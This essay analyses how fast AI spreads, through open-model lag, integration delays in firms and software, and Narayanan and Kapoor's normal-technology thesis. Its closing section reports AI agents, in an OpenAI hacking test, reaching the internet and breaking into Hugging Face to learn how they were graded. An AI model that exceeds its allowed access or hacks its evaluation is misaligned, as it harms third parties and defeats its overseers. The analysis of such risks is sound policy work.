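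*How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, offers more direct evidence on the lag by comparing results on public and private benchmarks. It finds that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's estimate, four months would become nearly eight. But people who run private tests often use outside companies to host open models so that the questions stay secret, and a poorly configured host can make a model look worse than it is.

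A lower score also matters less to some users than to others. A slightly weaker open model that will write exploits is more useful to an attacker than a closed model that refuses, although a security company with approved access to the closed model would prefer the closed one. Open models can also be cheaper. At advertised prices, one full attempt at AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so $85 would pay for about 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model. Repeated attempts help when a model succeeds only occasionally and the user can easily tell when it has, but they can't make up for an ability the model lacks altogether.

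Open models may well trail closed ones by more than four months in practice, but it is hard to argue that their capabilities exist only on benchmarks. In October 2026, Epoch reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits for six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each, working from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used DeepSeek's R1, the much-publicised open model of January 2025, for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's models a commercial success.

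### Rare actors and misleading averages

The people who matter most for misuse may not show up in an average. If one in a million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users wanted to attack a hospital's computers, that would be 1,200 people, far too few to affect any adoption figure. A survey of 5,119 adults, the size of Pew's February 2026 survey, would have about a one in 200 chance of including even one such person.

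OpenAI can try to close those 1,200 accounts, but it can't stop their owners from turning to an open-weight model. They would still need the skill to run one. In 2022, Cottier thought that running a single copy of BLOOM would take an excellent computer science graduate about three months. That probably excluded most would-be attackers, but the barrier is lower now. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year.

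An average waiting time can mislead in the same way. If costs fall by two-thirds each year, three groups with budgets of $50 million, $1 million and $10,000 would wait 0.6, 4.2 and 8.4 years to train the $100 million model from the earlier calculation, an average of 4.4 years. But the richest group would have the model in less than eight months, and if it then published the weights, the other two would have it as well.

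How much the average wait matters therefore depends on how many people it takes to cause the harm. A flood of fake product reviews gets worse as more people join in, so the average wait is a reasonable guide to when it will become serious. But a single group can shut down a hospital's records system, so what matters there is when the first willing group gets a capable enough model.

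## How fast is AI being built into institutions and workflows?

An attacker can use a capable model as soon as they can run it, but a hospital has to reorganise its security work before it can defend itself with the same model. The need for similar integration delayed the effects of many earlier technologies, and economists studied this delay long before anyone asked about AI.

### Electric motors in steam-age factories

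The best-known case is the electric motor. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, yet in 1899 electric motors made up less than 5 per cent of the capacity that drove machinery in US factories, as the economic historian Paul David (1990) reported in *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Their share reached half roughly two decades later.

A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which turned the machines through shafts and belts. History News Network describes multi-story factories built around that engine, with all the belts running at the same speed. Early buyers of electric motors mostly replaced only the engine and kept this arrangement. In the 1920s, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* in Faster, Please!, factories started to adopt "unit drive", in which each machine has its own motor. An owner could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, stop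 one without stopping the rest, and use a lighter, single-story building. The largest gains therefore required a new factory as well as new motors.

David thought the delay happened mainly because scrapping a steam-powered factory that still worked was unprofitable. Electrification went fastest in industries such as tobacco and transport equipment, where demand was growing and companies were building new factories anyway. Elsewhere, owners tended to wait until their old buildings wore out.

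AI could spread through workplaces faster than electric motors did, because offices have no drive shafts to replace and a firm can start using a chatbot without moving to a new building. But a hospital's old records system also still works, and replacing it costs a lot of money before it saves any. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* defends the parallel between electrification and computers against sceptics who argued that the two had little in common. Even if the parallel extends to AI, it only explains why integration comes later than purchase and can't be used to predict the length of the delay.

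### Buying, deploying and relying on a technology

Fichman and Kemerer (1999) measured a similar delay in business software in *The illusory diffusion of innovation*. They compared how many firms had acquired a technology over time with how many had deployed it, and called the difference the *assimilation gap*. If 600 of 1,000 firms have bought a program and 200 have deployed it, the gap is 40 percentage points.

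The gap was very large for CASE tools, programs that help developers design and write other programs, and more moderate for relational databases and a group of high-level programming languages. Fichman and Kemerer advised caution about concluding from sales that a technology will become widely used. The same caution applies to sales of AI to businesses, since a firm can buy a licence for every employee and most of them may never log in.

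Countries can also acquire a technology early and make little use of it. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2018) studied the spread of technologies across countries over two centuries. They distinguish the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, from how intensively the country then uses it. Adoption lags in poor and rich countries have converged. Comin (2016), comparing 25 technologies, notes that mobile phones and the internet reached developed and developing countries within very few years. But poor countries have fallen further behind in how much they use the technologies they adopt, and Comin and Mestieri argue that this is why incomes diverged in the twentieth century.

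The date when a country's firms first use AI is a poor predictor of how much of the country's work will depend on AI ten years later. Similarly, a country that imported tractors early may still plough most of its fields without them.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses "diffusion" to mean the spread of a technology through the productive economy. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a country gains more power from spreading a general-purpose technology across many industries than from inventing it first. Spreading it takes many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant laboratories. Narayanan and Kapoor name Ding as an influence on their framework in *AI as Normal Technology*. In this report's terms, Ding is mostly concerned with integration. A government could therefore want AI to diffuse quickly at home in Ding's sense while using export controls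 to slow its diffusion abroad in the sense of proliferation.

### How far AI reaches inside American firms

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest data on AI integration in the United States. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau added detailed questions about AI to its regular business survey. The bureau samples about 1.2 million nonfarm businesses with employees and asks each one to respond once every 12 weeks for a year. About 117,000 businesses answered during those months, a response rate of around 10 per cent.

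Bonney and colleagues looked at three layers of AI use: whether a firm uses AI at all, which of its business functions use it, and which tasks its workers use it for. At the first layer, 18 per cent of firms used AI in a business function, and those firms employed 32 per cent of workers. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, between 50 and 60 per cent used AI. Firms' stated plans implied that the share of all firms using AI would reach 22 per cent within six months, about what the Census Bureau found in July 2026.

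At the second layer, most adopters used AI in only a small part of the business. About 57 per cent of adopters used it in three or fewer functions, so only about 8 per cent of all firms used it in four or more. The most common functions were sales and marketing (52 per cent of adopters), strategy and business development (45 per cent) and IT (41 per cent). Firms were least likely to use AI in production, distribution and sourcing. A manufacturer that uses AI to write advertisements counts as an adopter even if its factory runs as before.

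The third layer is use by workers. Workers used AI in their tasks at 23 per cent of firms, which accounted for 41 per cent of employment. The most common use of generative AI was writing or editing, at 85 per cent, followed by searching for information or technical help at 50 per cent and analysing documents at 47 per cent. About 65 per cent of firms used it for three or fewer tasks.

More firms had workers using AI than had adopted it in a business function, so at least 5 per cent of all firms must have had workers who used AI although the firm had not adopted it. The true share is higher, because Bonney and colleagues also found firms that had adopted AI but whose workers did not use it in their tasks. Such a firm might run AI inside its accounting or advertising software without any worker using a chatbot.

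Firms mostly added AI to existing work. Two-thirds used it only to help people with tasks, not to replace tasks or create new ones. Of the firms that replaced tasks, 71 per cent replaced only a small number. Two per cent of firms reported that AI had reduced employment.

Those reductions were more likely in firms that used AI in more functions and had invested more in their operations to support it. Once the researchers took these two factors into account, the number of tasks for which workers used AI had no significant link to job losses. This fits the idea that a firm changes more when it reorganises around AI than when employees find their own uses for it. Firms with broader AI use also performed better commercially, but *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports only correlations, and successful firms may have more money to spend on AI.

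A manager who fills in the survey may not know what employees do with their own accounts, so the figures for workers could be too low. The number of functions is also only a rough measure of integration. A firm that rebuilt its whole sales department around AI would report one function, while a firm that tried a chatbot once in each of six departments would report six.

In *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, Alex Imas uses the term "adoption margin" for everything between access to AI and the value people get from it, including which tasks they choose and whether their organisation gives them a reason to use it. He cites survey evidence that encouragement from managers and training in the tools both matter. A firm can provide both without buying a better model, which is some evidence that integration depends on more than capability.

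### More code, slightly more software

Software is a good place to follow a gain from one person's task to a finished product, because programmers adopted generative AI early and leave detailed public records of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, when fewer programmers used AI. Some of the data on who used the tools came from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells one of them.

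The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as a programmer types. Interactive agents write and edit code alongside the programmer, and autonomous agents work on assignments alone. The table shows their combined effect on each stage of software production.

| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
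| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Developers produced 17 times as much code but only 30 per cent more releases. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, while human work at the next stage stays the same. The output of the next stage is then multiplied by

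G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The number θ measures how much the next stage's output depends on its input. For small changes, 1 per cent more input yields θ per cent more output. The number σ measures how easily extra input can make up for a shortage of human work, and a value below 1 means that extra input mostly can't. The researchers found that θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25 best fitted the effects of autocomplete, and this value of σ makes ρ equal to −3.

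Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228 per cent, so A is 3.28 at the first stage. The formula then gives 54 per cent more files changed. Repeating the calculation for each later stage gives 30 per cent more commits, 19 per cent more pull requests, 13 per cent more projects and 9 per cent more releases. The measured increase in releases was 10 per cent.

If autocomplete produced unlimited code, A would be infinite, but the same calculation would still give only about 9.5 per cent more releases. People would have so much code to review that more would hardly help. The researchers call their model highly stylised and consider these values suggestive, but the example shows how an enormous gain at one task can increase final output only slightly.

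The newer agents did better than this calculation allows because they do more than write code. An autonomous agent can produce a whole pull request, so a person only has to review it. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving towards the end of the process as AI improves, and that the gap between code and releases may narrow.

They also checked whether people were using the extra software. By April 2026, developers were adding about 100,000 new apps a month to Apple's App Store, up from between 30,000 and 50,000 before agents became common. But each month's new apps together got no more use in their first three months than the smaller monthly batches had before. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. The researchers can't tell whether many of the new apps were poor or people had not yet found them.

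The data leave out software that companies write for their own use, where gains might be larger. They also cover barely a year of agent use.

An earlier study found a similar contrast between the amount of AI-written code and its effect. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States. Yet AI had raised programmers' productivity by only 3.6 per cent by the end of 2024, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. Experienced programmers accounted for the whole gain, although beginners used AI for more of their code.

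### Use without permission

The strongest argument against the claim that integration is slow is that people can use AI without waiting for their institutions. Scott Alexander, a doctor and writer, made this argument in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. He thinks the most aggressive adopters determine how fast AI spreads, so evidence about cautious hospitals and courts is misleading.

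A doctor can ask a chatbot to look for mistakes in a treatment plan without telling anyone, whereas a hospital that wanted an older predictive tool had to hold meetings, pay a supplier, connect the tool to its records and train its staff. Alexander cited a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and said the figure felt right from his experience in the San Francisco Bay Area. He also cited a survey in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in one year. Lawyers' use became public mainly when they submitted invented cases to a court. He argued that a lawyer can consult AI like a paralegal because it is general and in some ways similar to a human assistant.

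Narayanan and Kapoor think figures like these exaggerate the risk. They cite the American Medical Association survey in which only about 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. They argue that most tasks are mundane even in a dangerous field, and that a second opinion can catch errors even when the AI is unreliable. Doctors also know the difference between checking a diagnosis and handing the decision over. Malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation give them reasons not to hand it over.

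The 76 and 12 per cent figures are hard to compare, because "clinical decisions" covers much more than second opinions. A doctor who checks a dose with ChatGPT could count in the first figure and not the second. Both figures are now old, and neither measures whether doctors followed the advice.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a good point about liability, since a doctor is responsible for a decision whether or not a chatbot contributed to it. But liability works best when someone can trace the error. A judge who looks up an invented case can see that it doesn't exist, while a patient harmed by a poor treatment plan may never learn that it came from a chatbot. A hospital also can't write sensible rules for a practice it doesn't know about.

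Alexander therefore has good evidence that use can spread without integration, but not that integration is fast. Every doctor in a hospital could consult a chatbot privately without changing the hospital's records, contracts or division of labour.

Building AI properly into medical work also takes effort. Second Thoughts' *Short Takes #2* describes how Ambience, which makes AI tools for recording medical notes, had to design separate workflows for a long list of specialties. Cardiologists, for example, record information differently from general practitioners.

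Alexander also argues that AI companies, governments and the armed forces are the only adopters that really matter. AI companies face little regulation, and their staff are unusually good at using AI. If these companies use it to speed up their own research, the models available to everyone could improve very quickly, even while the average firm uses AI only to write advertisements. He cited a statement by Microsoft's chief executive that AI wrote 30 per cent of the company's code, and a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI at least several times a week. He also noted that the US Defense Department had just signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies.

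The argument about AI companies is reasonable, and surveys of ordinary businesses can't refute it. But the share of a company's code written by AI is weak evidence for it, since Demirer and colleagues found that releases grew far less than code did. Research also has bottlenecks, such as computing for experiments and the judgement to choose them. Better evidence would measure how much sooner a company reaches results it would have reached anyway.

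### Would more capable AI remove the barriers?

Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect better models to remove the barriers to integration. They argue that AI tends to speed up parts of a workflow that were never the bottleneck, because computers and other earlier technologies had already made the easy gains there. The real bottlenecks often come from regulation or from organisations that can't coordinate. Their example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. They also note that OpenAI now sends engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, which they see as a sign that developers are accepting that adoption takes slow, practical work.

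The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagreed in a December 2025 essay, calling the appeal to slow diffusion an excuse for capabilities the models still lack. Companies hire people all the time without redesigning themselves. Patel argued that an AI able to do a whole job would be easier to take on than a person, because it could read a company's documents in minutes and share what it learned with its copies. On this view, OpenAI has to send engineers to John Deere because its models can't yet learn the business on their own. If Patel is right, the comparison with factory electrification would no longer apply once models are good enough, since a firm could put an AI in an existing job.

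Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took a position between the two when Patel interviewed him in February 2026, describing diffusion as very fast but not instant. A large company that wants Anthropic's coding tool still has to get it through legal, security and compliance checks, and its senior managers have to understand why they should pay for it. Amodei said individual developers and young start-ups adopt such a product many months before large enterprises do. He sells AI to large enterprises, so he has an interest in blaming delays on their procedures. But if start-ups do adopt the same product sooner, the model's capability alone can't explain the difference.

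A large firm can take much longer than a start-up to approve any one AI product, even though large firms are more likely to use AI in the Census results. A large firm has more departments in which someone might start using it.

Programming fits both explanations. Generative AI has advanced furthest in this field, as Patel's view would predict. The institutional barriers are also low, because most programmers need no licence, and they can test code before anyone relies on it. The most informative cases would be ones where the AI is clearly good enough but people still can't use it.

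A reader's comment on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten describes a job close to the public sector that is mostly writing. The employer blocks ordinary AI products and provides a basic chatbot, but does not promote AI, and most colleagues who mention it think it constantly makes things up. The reader thinks even older models could help with much of the editing, and saved about half an hour one day by using Claude on a personal laptop while working from home. One comment can't show how common this is, but the model's ability to edit text was plainly not the barrier in this office.

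*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, treats capability, deployment and the transformation of society as three separate things to forecast. Some barriers to deployment do depend on capability. Programmers review AI-written code partly because it contains mistakes, so code from more reliable models would need less review. Ambience might not have to design a workflow for each specialty if a model could learn how cardiologists take notes by watching them. Patel is probably right about such barriers, and the effect of agents on software releases is early evidence for his view.

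Other barriers depend on who has the authority to decide. If the law requires a doctor to sign a prescription, a better model can draft it but can't lawfully sign it. A company that uses AI for its legal work still wants someone it can sue if the advice is wrong. A perfect record might persuade people to relax these requirements, but those whose income or status depends on them may resist. The delay could last decades, as it has in air traffic control, or a government that fears falling behind could end it in a few months.

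Alexander thinks a superintelligent system could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. AI would then be removing barriers to its own integration, but this assumes a system far more capable than the ones people use now. Officials who resisted could still delay integration until someone overruled or replaced them.

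## Which kind of diffusion does the normal-technology thesis rely on?

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy, mainly because organisational barriers like these slow its integration. Evidence about intensity of use supports this prediction. They think proliferation is fast, and they base their views on misuse on a different argument. They set out these views in three texts between April 2025 and May 2026, then revised some of them after OpenAI lost control of some of its own AI agents in July 2026.

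### How Narayanan and Kapoor define diffusion

In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages. *Invention* is the development of new methods, such as large language models, and *innovation* is the development of products that use them. *Adoption* is a decision by a person, team or firm to use a technology, and *diffusion* is the wider social process through which adoption increases. In an example from Narayanan's World Bank slides, researchers invent language models, a company builds them into a code editor, and individuals use the editor to make simple apps. The last stage, which he calls adaptation, is "extreme personalization", presumably software tailored to each user.

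Diffusion in this sense begins with user adoption. The essay adds that a sufficiently disruptive technology may also require changes to firms, social norms and laws, in which case diffusion includes integration. The definition does not separate proliferation from adoption, so a criminal group that started using an open-weight model would count as one more adopter, however much damage it could do.

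Because the definition includes changes to law, slow lawmaking can itself slow diffusion. Suppose a legislature takes fifteen years to let AI sign prescriptions. Existing law keeps AI prescribing from becoming normal practice in the meantime, so the legislature has time to adapt the law. But people could make sexual deepfakes without any legislature acting first, so slow lawmaking only left victims without protection for longer.

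### Evidence from high-stakes decisions

The essay's most direct evidence of slowness comes from fields where mistakes can do serious harm. For an earlier paper, *Against Predictive Optimization*, Narayanan and Kapoor helped compile a list of about 50 applications in which organisations use machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit a crime or a parent will mistreat a child, and then make decisions about them. Most of these applications use statistical methods that are decades old, usually regression, which fits a simple formula to a few hand-picked facts about each person. More complex methods are rare, and none of the applications uses transformers, the design behind current language models. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that in these fields diffusion lags decades behind innovation.

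This is good evidence that institutions are slow to take up new methods. But the applications have spread widely, as the essay acknowledges. If a court keeps a defendant in jail because of a mistaken risk score, it makes little difference to the defendant whether the score came from a regression or a transformer. A legislator who wants to protect defendants from bad predictions therefore gains little time from the slow arrival of newer methods.

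Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason for the lag. Their example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made by Epic, an American supplier of hospital records software. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis. In the tests, the tool was therefore partly detecting that a doctor had already recognised the illness. That information isn't available when a hospital needs an early warning.

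Errors like this are hard to catch in a complex model with many inputs, so organisations have reason to be cautious and test for a long time. Regulation adds to the caution. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, for example, and the EU's AI Act puts strict requirements on high-risk uses. Still, hospitals don't always wait for thorough testing. They were running the sepsis tool before its makers had found the error.

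Self-driving cars are better evidence that safety slows AI down. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, became better than any human within hours. Developers improved self-driving cars through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because each step onto busier roads put people at risk. Regulators also revoked the licence of Cruise, which took more risks than its competitor Waymo, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider the revocation a large part of the reason Cruise fell behind. An agency that can withdraw a licence doesn't need a new statute each time the technology improves.

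"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that diffusion will stay slow in high-stakes tasks, and says that governments can and must regulate new high-stakes tasks as they arise. Its example of such regulation is the response to the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices fell suddenly and automated high-frequency trading seems to have played a part. Regulators then introduced new curbs, such as circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far. The example is less reassuring than the prediction, because regulators introduced these curbs only after traders had automated a consequential activity and the market had crashed. The essay also leaves out military AI, which it says involves classified capabilities and needs its own analysis, so its predictions don't cover one of the adopters that Alexander considers most important.

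### Could adoption outrun regulators?

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that people could adopt AI so rapidly that regulators would be unable to intervene until it was too late, and they do not claim that slow diffusion guarantees time for law to adapt. In April 2025 they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, even where no regulation prevented it, but they called the adoption rate of new applications a key metric to track. They also wrote that slow regulation is a problem even if diffusion never speeds up.

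They therefore doubt the fourth step of the time-to-adapt argument, that law can change at least as fast as the effects of AI arrive. Anyone who cites them to show that law has time to adapt needs other support for that step.

Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of transport with social media explains part of the doubt about whether law will adapt in time. When a self-driving car hits someone, investigators can usually trace the accident to a fault, and the company's reputation suffers at once. It is much harder to prove that a social media company's recommendation algorithm damaged someone's health or a country's politics, and the research is still contested. Transport has also had more than a century to develop safety standards. In the early decades of the car, people did not regard safety as the manufacturer's responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor think regulators were slow to act on social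 media, and they expect some uses of AI to resemble it. In those cases law could be late even if the technology spread over decades, because legislators would still lack an agreed account of the harm.

"AI as Normal Technology" defends existing law by arguing that most high-risk sectors already have rules that apply whether or not a company uses AI. It also notes that US state legislatures considered 700 AI-related bills in 2024 and passed dozens. The first point matters more, since the number of bills is weak evidence that they address the right problems.

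In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to the thesis in AI as Normal Technology, partly to correct readers who had taken "normal" to mean predictable. They write that AI companions and the harmful effects of flattering chatbots, including what people call "AI psychosis", took most observers by surprise. These harms require only user adoption, since a chatbot can encourage a vulnerable person's delusions without any employer or hospital changing its practices. Narayanan and Kapoor call the social effects of AI over the next three to five years "anyone's guess", even if capabilities stay as they are. They conclude that policymakers will have to react nimbly, which is hard to reconcile with treating the thesis as permission to wait.

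### "Deployment is not diffusion"

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish diffusion from "deployment", by which they mean availability. Most of the evidence they offer against rapid diffusion, such as the small share of ChatGPT users who chose thinking models, concerns intensity of use.

The guide then divides diffusion into two kinds. Individuals have to learn to use AI and adapt to it, which they do slowly but fairly predictably. Organisations and governments may have to change their structures or laws, which often requires collective action and is much less certain.

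The prediction that diffusion will take decades therefore depends more on how quickly organisations integrate AI than on how many people use it or for how long. Nearly everyone could use a chatbot every week without disproving the prediction, as long as organisations were slow to rebuild their work. Today's low hours of use support it less directly. They would be a poor guide to the next decade if Patel is right that a sufficiently capable AI could take over an existing job without any reorganisation, and a much better one if every firm has to redesign its work first.

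In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor promised an in-depth analysis of the speed of diffusion. As of early September 2026, *At a glance*, their list of their most important essays, included pieces on legal services and software engineering but no general study of diffusion speed. The list is a selection, and they planned to finish a book on the thesis in late 2026, so the study may still appear. Until it does, the claim that AI will diffuse on the same timescale as electricity rests on historical analogy and studies of particular sectors.

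### Two meanings of "deployed"

Narayanan and Kapoor restate the thesis in the guide, writing that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". They infer that people can worry less about the speed of development and concentrate on deployment. Later in the guide, they write that the deployment of new capabilities is now "instantaneous". Together, these statements suggest that a risk could arrive almost as soon as a new capability does. If a company deploys a dangerous capability the day after developing it, the speed of development matters a great deal.

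On a charitable reading, "deployed" has two meanings. In the restatement, it means that someone uses AI for a real task, as when a hospital acts on a sepsis warning. In the later passage, it means that a company has released a feature. This is probably what Narayanan and Kapoor intended, because they also describe a long causal chain between a capability and its effect on society in the restatement. Regulators can intervene at several stages before a hospital relies on a new model.

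But distinguishing the two meanings solves the problem only for users like the hospital. Someone who wants a model to write malicious code can use it minutes after its release, so for that person the two kinds of deployment happen on the same day. There are few steps between release and use at which anyone else can intervene.

The guide partly allows for this, because it describes the economic and safety arguments as largely separate. The economic argument is that better capabilities will not overcome the barriers to diffusion. The safety argument is that people can keep AI under control without solving *alignment*, the problem of making a system behave as its developer or user intends. Narayanan and Kapoor say that readers can accept one and reject the other, so the argument that offices will change slowly is not in itself a reason to think AI is safe.

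### Attackers can skip integration

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepted much of the economic argument. He observed that three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, economic growth was average, US unemployment was under 5 per cent, and employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, whose jobs had recently seemed vulnerable. But he asked what would follow if the thesis was wrong. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Thompson expects AI to become dangerous quickly in many fields, because models develop abilities their developers did not foresee. He thinks this could justify extraordinary regulation, including preventing companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

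They replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026. They say that only their labour-market argument depends on the speed of diffusion. An attacker, they write, "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their argument about misuse depends instead on society's resilience and on the *offence–defence balance*, meaning whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more.

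They also estimate that publicly available capabilities trail the most advanced ones by "at most a few months". This is close to the measured open-weight lags, although Narayanan and Kapoor also count models that people can reach through a paid service. Their views on speed therefore differ sharply from one process to another:

| Process | Speed, according to Narayanan and Kapoor | What they infer |
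|---|---|---|
| Availability | Almost instant | Diffusion is probably slightly faster than before |
| User adoption and intensity of use | Slower than popular accounts suggest | AI has raised productivity only a little so far |
| Integration | Decades | Economic transformation will be gradual |
| Proliferation | Months | Restricting access buys little time, so governments should invest in resilience |

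Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason for optimism about misuse is the history of cybersecurity. For years, anyone has been able to download fuzzers, programs that find flaws in software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers search on a scale no human could match, yet they became mainly defensive tools, because defenders had the same programs as attackers and better access to the systems they were testing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to help defenders in a similar way.

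Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect the change to be painless. When malicious programs first spread across the internet, 15-year-olds were able to bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk because their defences are poor.

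The slow organisational change that protects jobs in Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument becomes a disadvantage when a hospital has to repair security flaws. Suppose a hospital gets access to a new closed model on the day of its release and uses it to find flaws in its records system. An equally capable open-weight model appears four months later, but the hospital needs nine months to test and install all the repairs. Attackers then have five months to find and use the remaining flaws.

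The fuzzer comparison is therefore most convincing for large software companies, which can repair their own products and send updates to customers. It is less convincing for organisations that depend on dozens of suppliers and can't easily shut their systems down. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this difference and want AI-assisted security testing to reach schools, hospitals and small businesses, along with rewards for researchers who report flaws in systems outside the technology industry. They stress that none of this will happen automatically.

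### The case against nonproliferation

The April 2025 essay already treated fast proliferation as something to prepare for. It lists "sudden proliferation", whether through an open-weight release or the theft of a closed model's weights, as a shock that may or may not cause harm. It recommends resilience, an idea it takes from Marchant, who described the pacing problem, and his co-author Stevens. They distinguish four ways to govern a new technology: risk analysis and precaution before harm occurs, and liability and resilience afterwards.

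Narayanan and Kapoor agree that risk analysis and precaution suit AI badly, because its risks are hard to identify before people use it. Liability works better but requires proof of what caused the harm, and it may discourage development. Resilience means preparing to limit the damage from harms that nobody can predict exactly. Governments could, for example, build early warning systems, require companies to report incidents and hire more technical experts. They say many such measures ease the pacing problem. For instance, a hospital with reliable backups will recover faster from a cyberattack whether or not legislators foresaw the method.

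Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation policies, such as export controls, licences to build powerful models and bans on open weights, partly because they think governments can't enforce them. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and even the most advanced ones cost little for a state. As that cost falls, governments would have to monitor more data centres. Criminals can ignore a licensing requirement. In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor also compared AI with nuclear weapons, which require enriched uranium. Even with that physical bottleneck, nuclear nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, they argue, so effective enforcement would mean restricting open-weight models and even paid access to capable closed ones.

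"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that restricting who can build advanced models would make society more fragile. If only a few companies could build them, many products would depend on the same model, and a single flaw could expose all of those products, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer outside researchers could study the models' safety. If someone leaked the weights, a country that had relied on keeping them secret would have few other defences.

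The May reply adds a political objection. Narayanan and Kapoor consider an intervention more extraordinary if it responds to harms that haven't happened yet, burdens people not directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They cite the US government's past restrictions on exporting encryption software and its criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The case shows that a government can misjudge a technology with both good and bad uses, but not that every such restriction is a mistake.

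The enforcement argument applies most strongly to states, which can afford to train their own models. It is weaker for a small criminal group that can't and may have to wait for someone else to publish one. A ban on open weights could delay such a group for much longer than a few months if other countries also enforced it. Getting them to do so would be difficult, since developers in China publish many of the best open-weight models.

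A delay of a few months can also be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that testing models before release could help defenders prepare, and that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They claim that the delay has little value unless someone uses it to strengthen defences. A supporter of nonproliferation could accept this and ask for both restrictions and stronger defences, so much of the remaining disagreement is about the downsides of the restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that one of their proposals, promoting open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control if anyone built one. They recommend pursuing this proposal cautiously and being ready to change course.

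The case for the normal-technology approach is stronger for biological weapons than for cyberattacks. A terrorist who gets instructions from a model still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Governments can screen orders for synthetic biology products and track dangerous materials, and these measures work regardless of where the terrorist found the instructions. A cyberattack has fewer physical steps at which to intervene, so defence depends more on thousands of organisations repairing their own systems.

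Resilience also depends heavily on government. Legislators have to fund it, agencies have to cooperate, and officials have to warn schools and hospitals quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the US federal government is not known for doing these things well, and that decades of accumulated procedure have weakened it. They think this is one reason why emergency action against a few AI companies looks attractive. Their own position therefore implies that lawmakers should hurry to address misuse, because dangerous capabilities spread within months and the defences Narayanan and Kapoor recommend depend on institutions that usually take years to act.

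### The break-in at Hugging Face

A security breach in July 2026 tested the claim that risks arise when AI is deployed, "not when it is developed". On July 16, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its infrastructure. A few days later, OpenAI said the agents were running on its models (Hendrix 2026, *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*). OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities internally and had made them less likely to refuse such tasks. Hundreds of agents had gained access to the internet and attacked Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded in the test.

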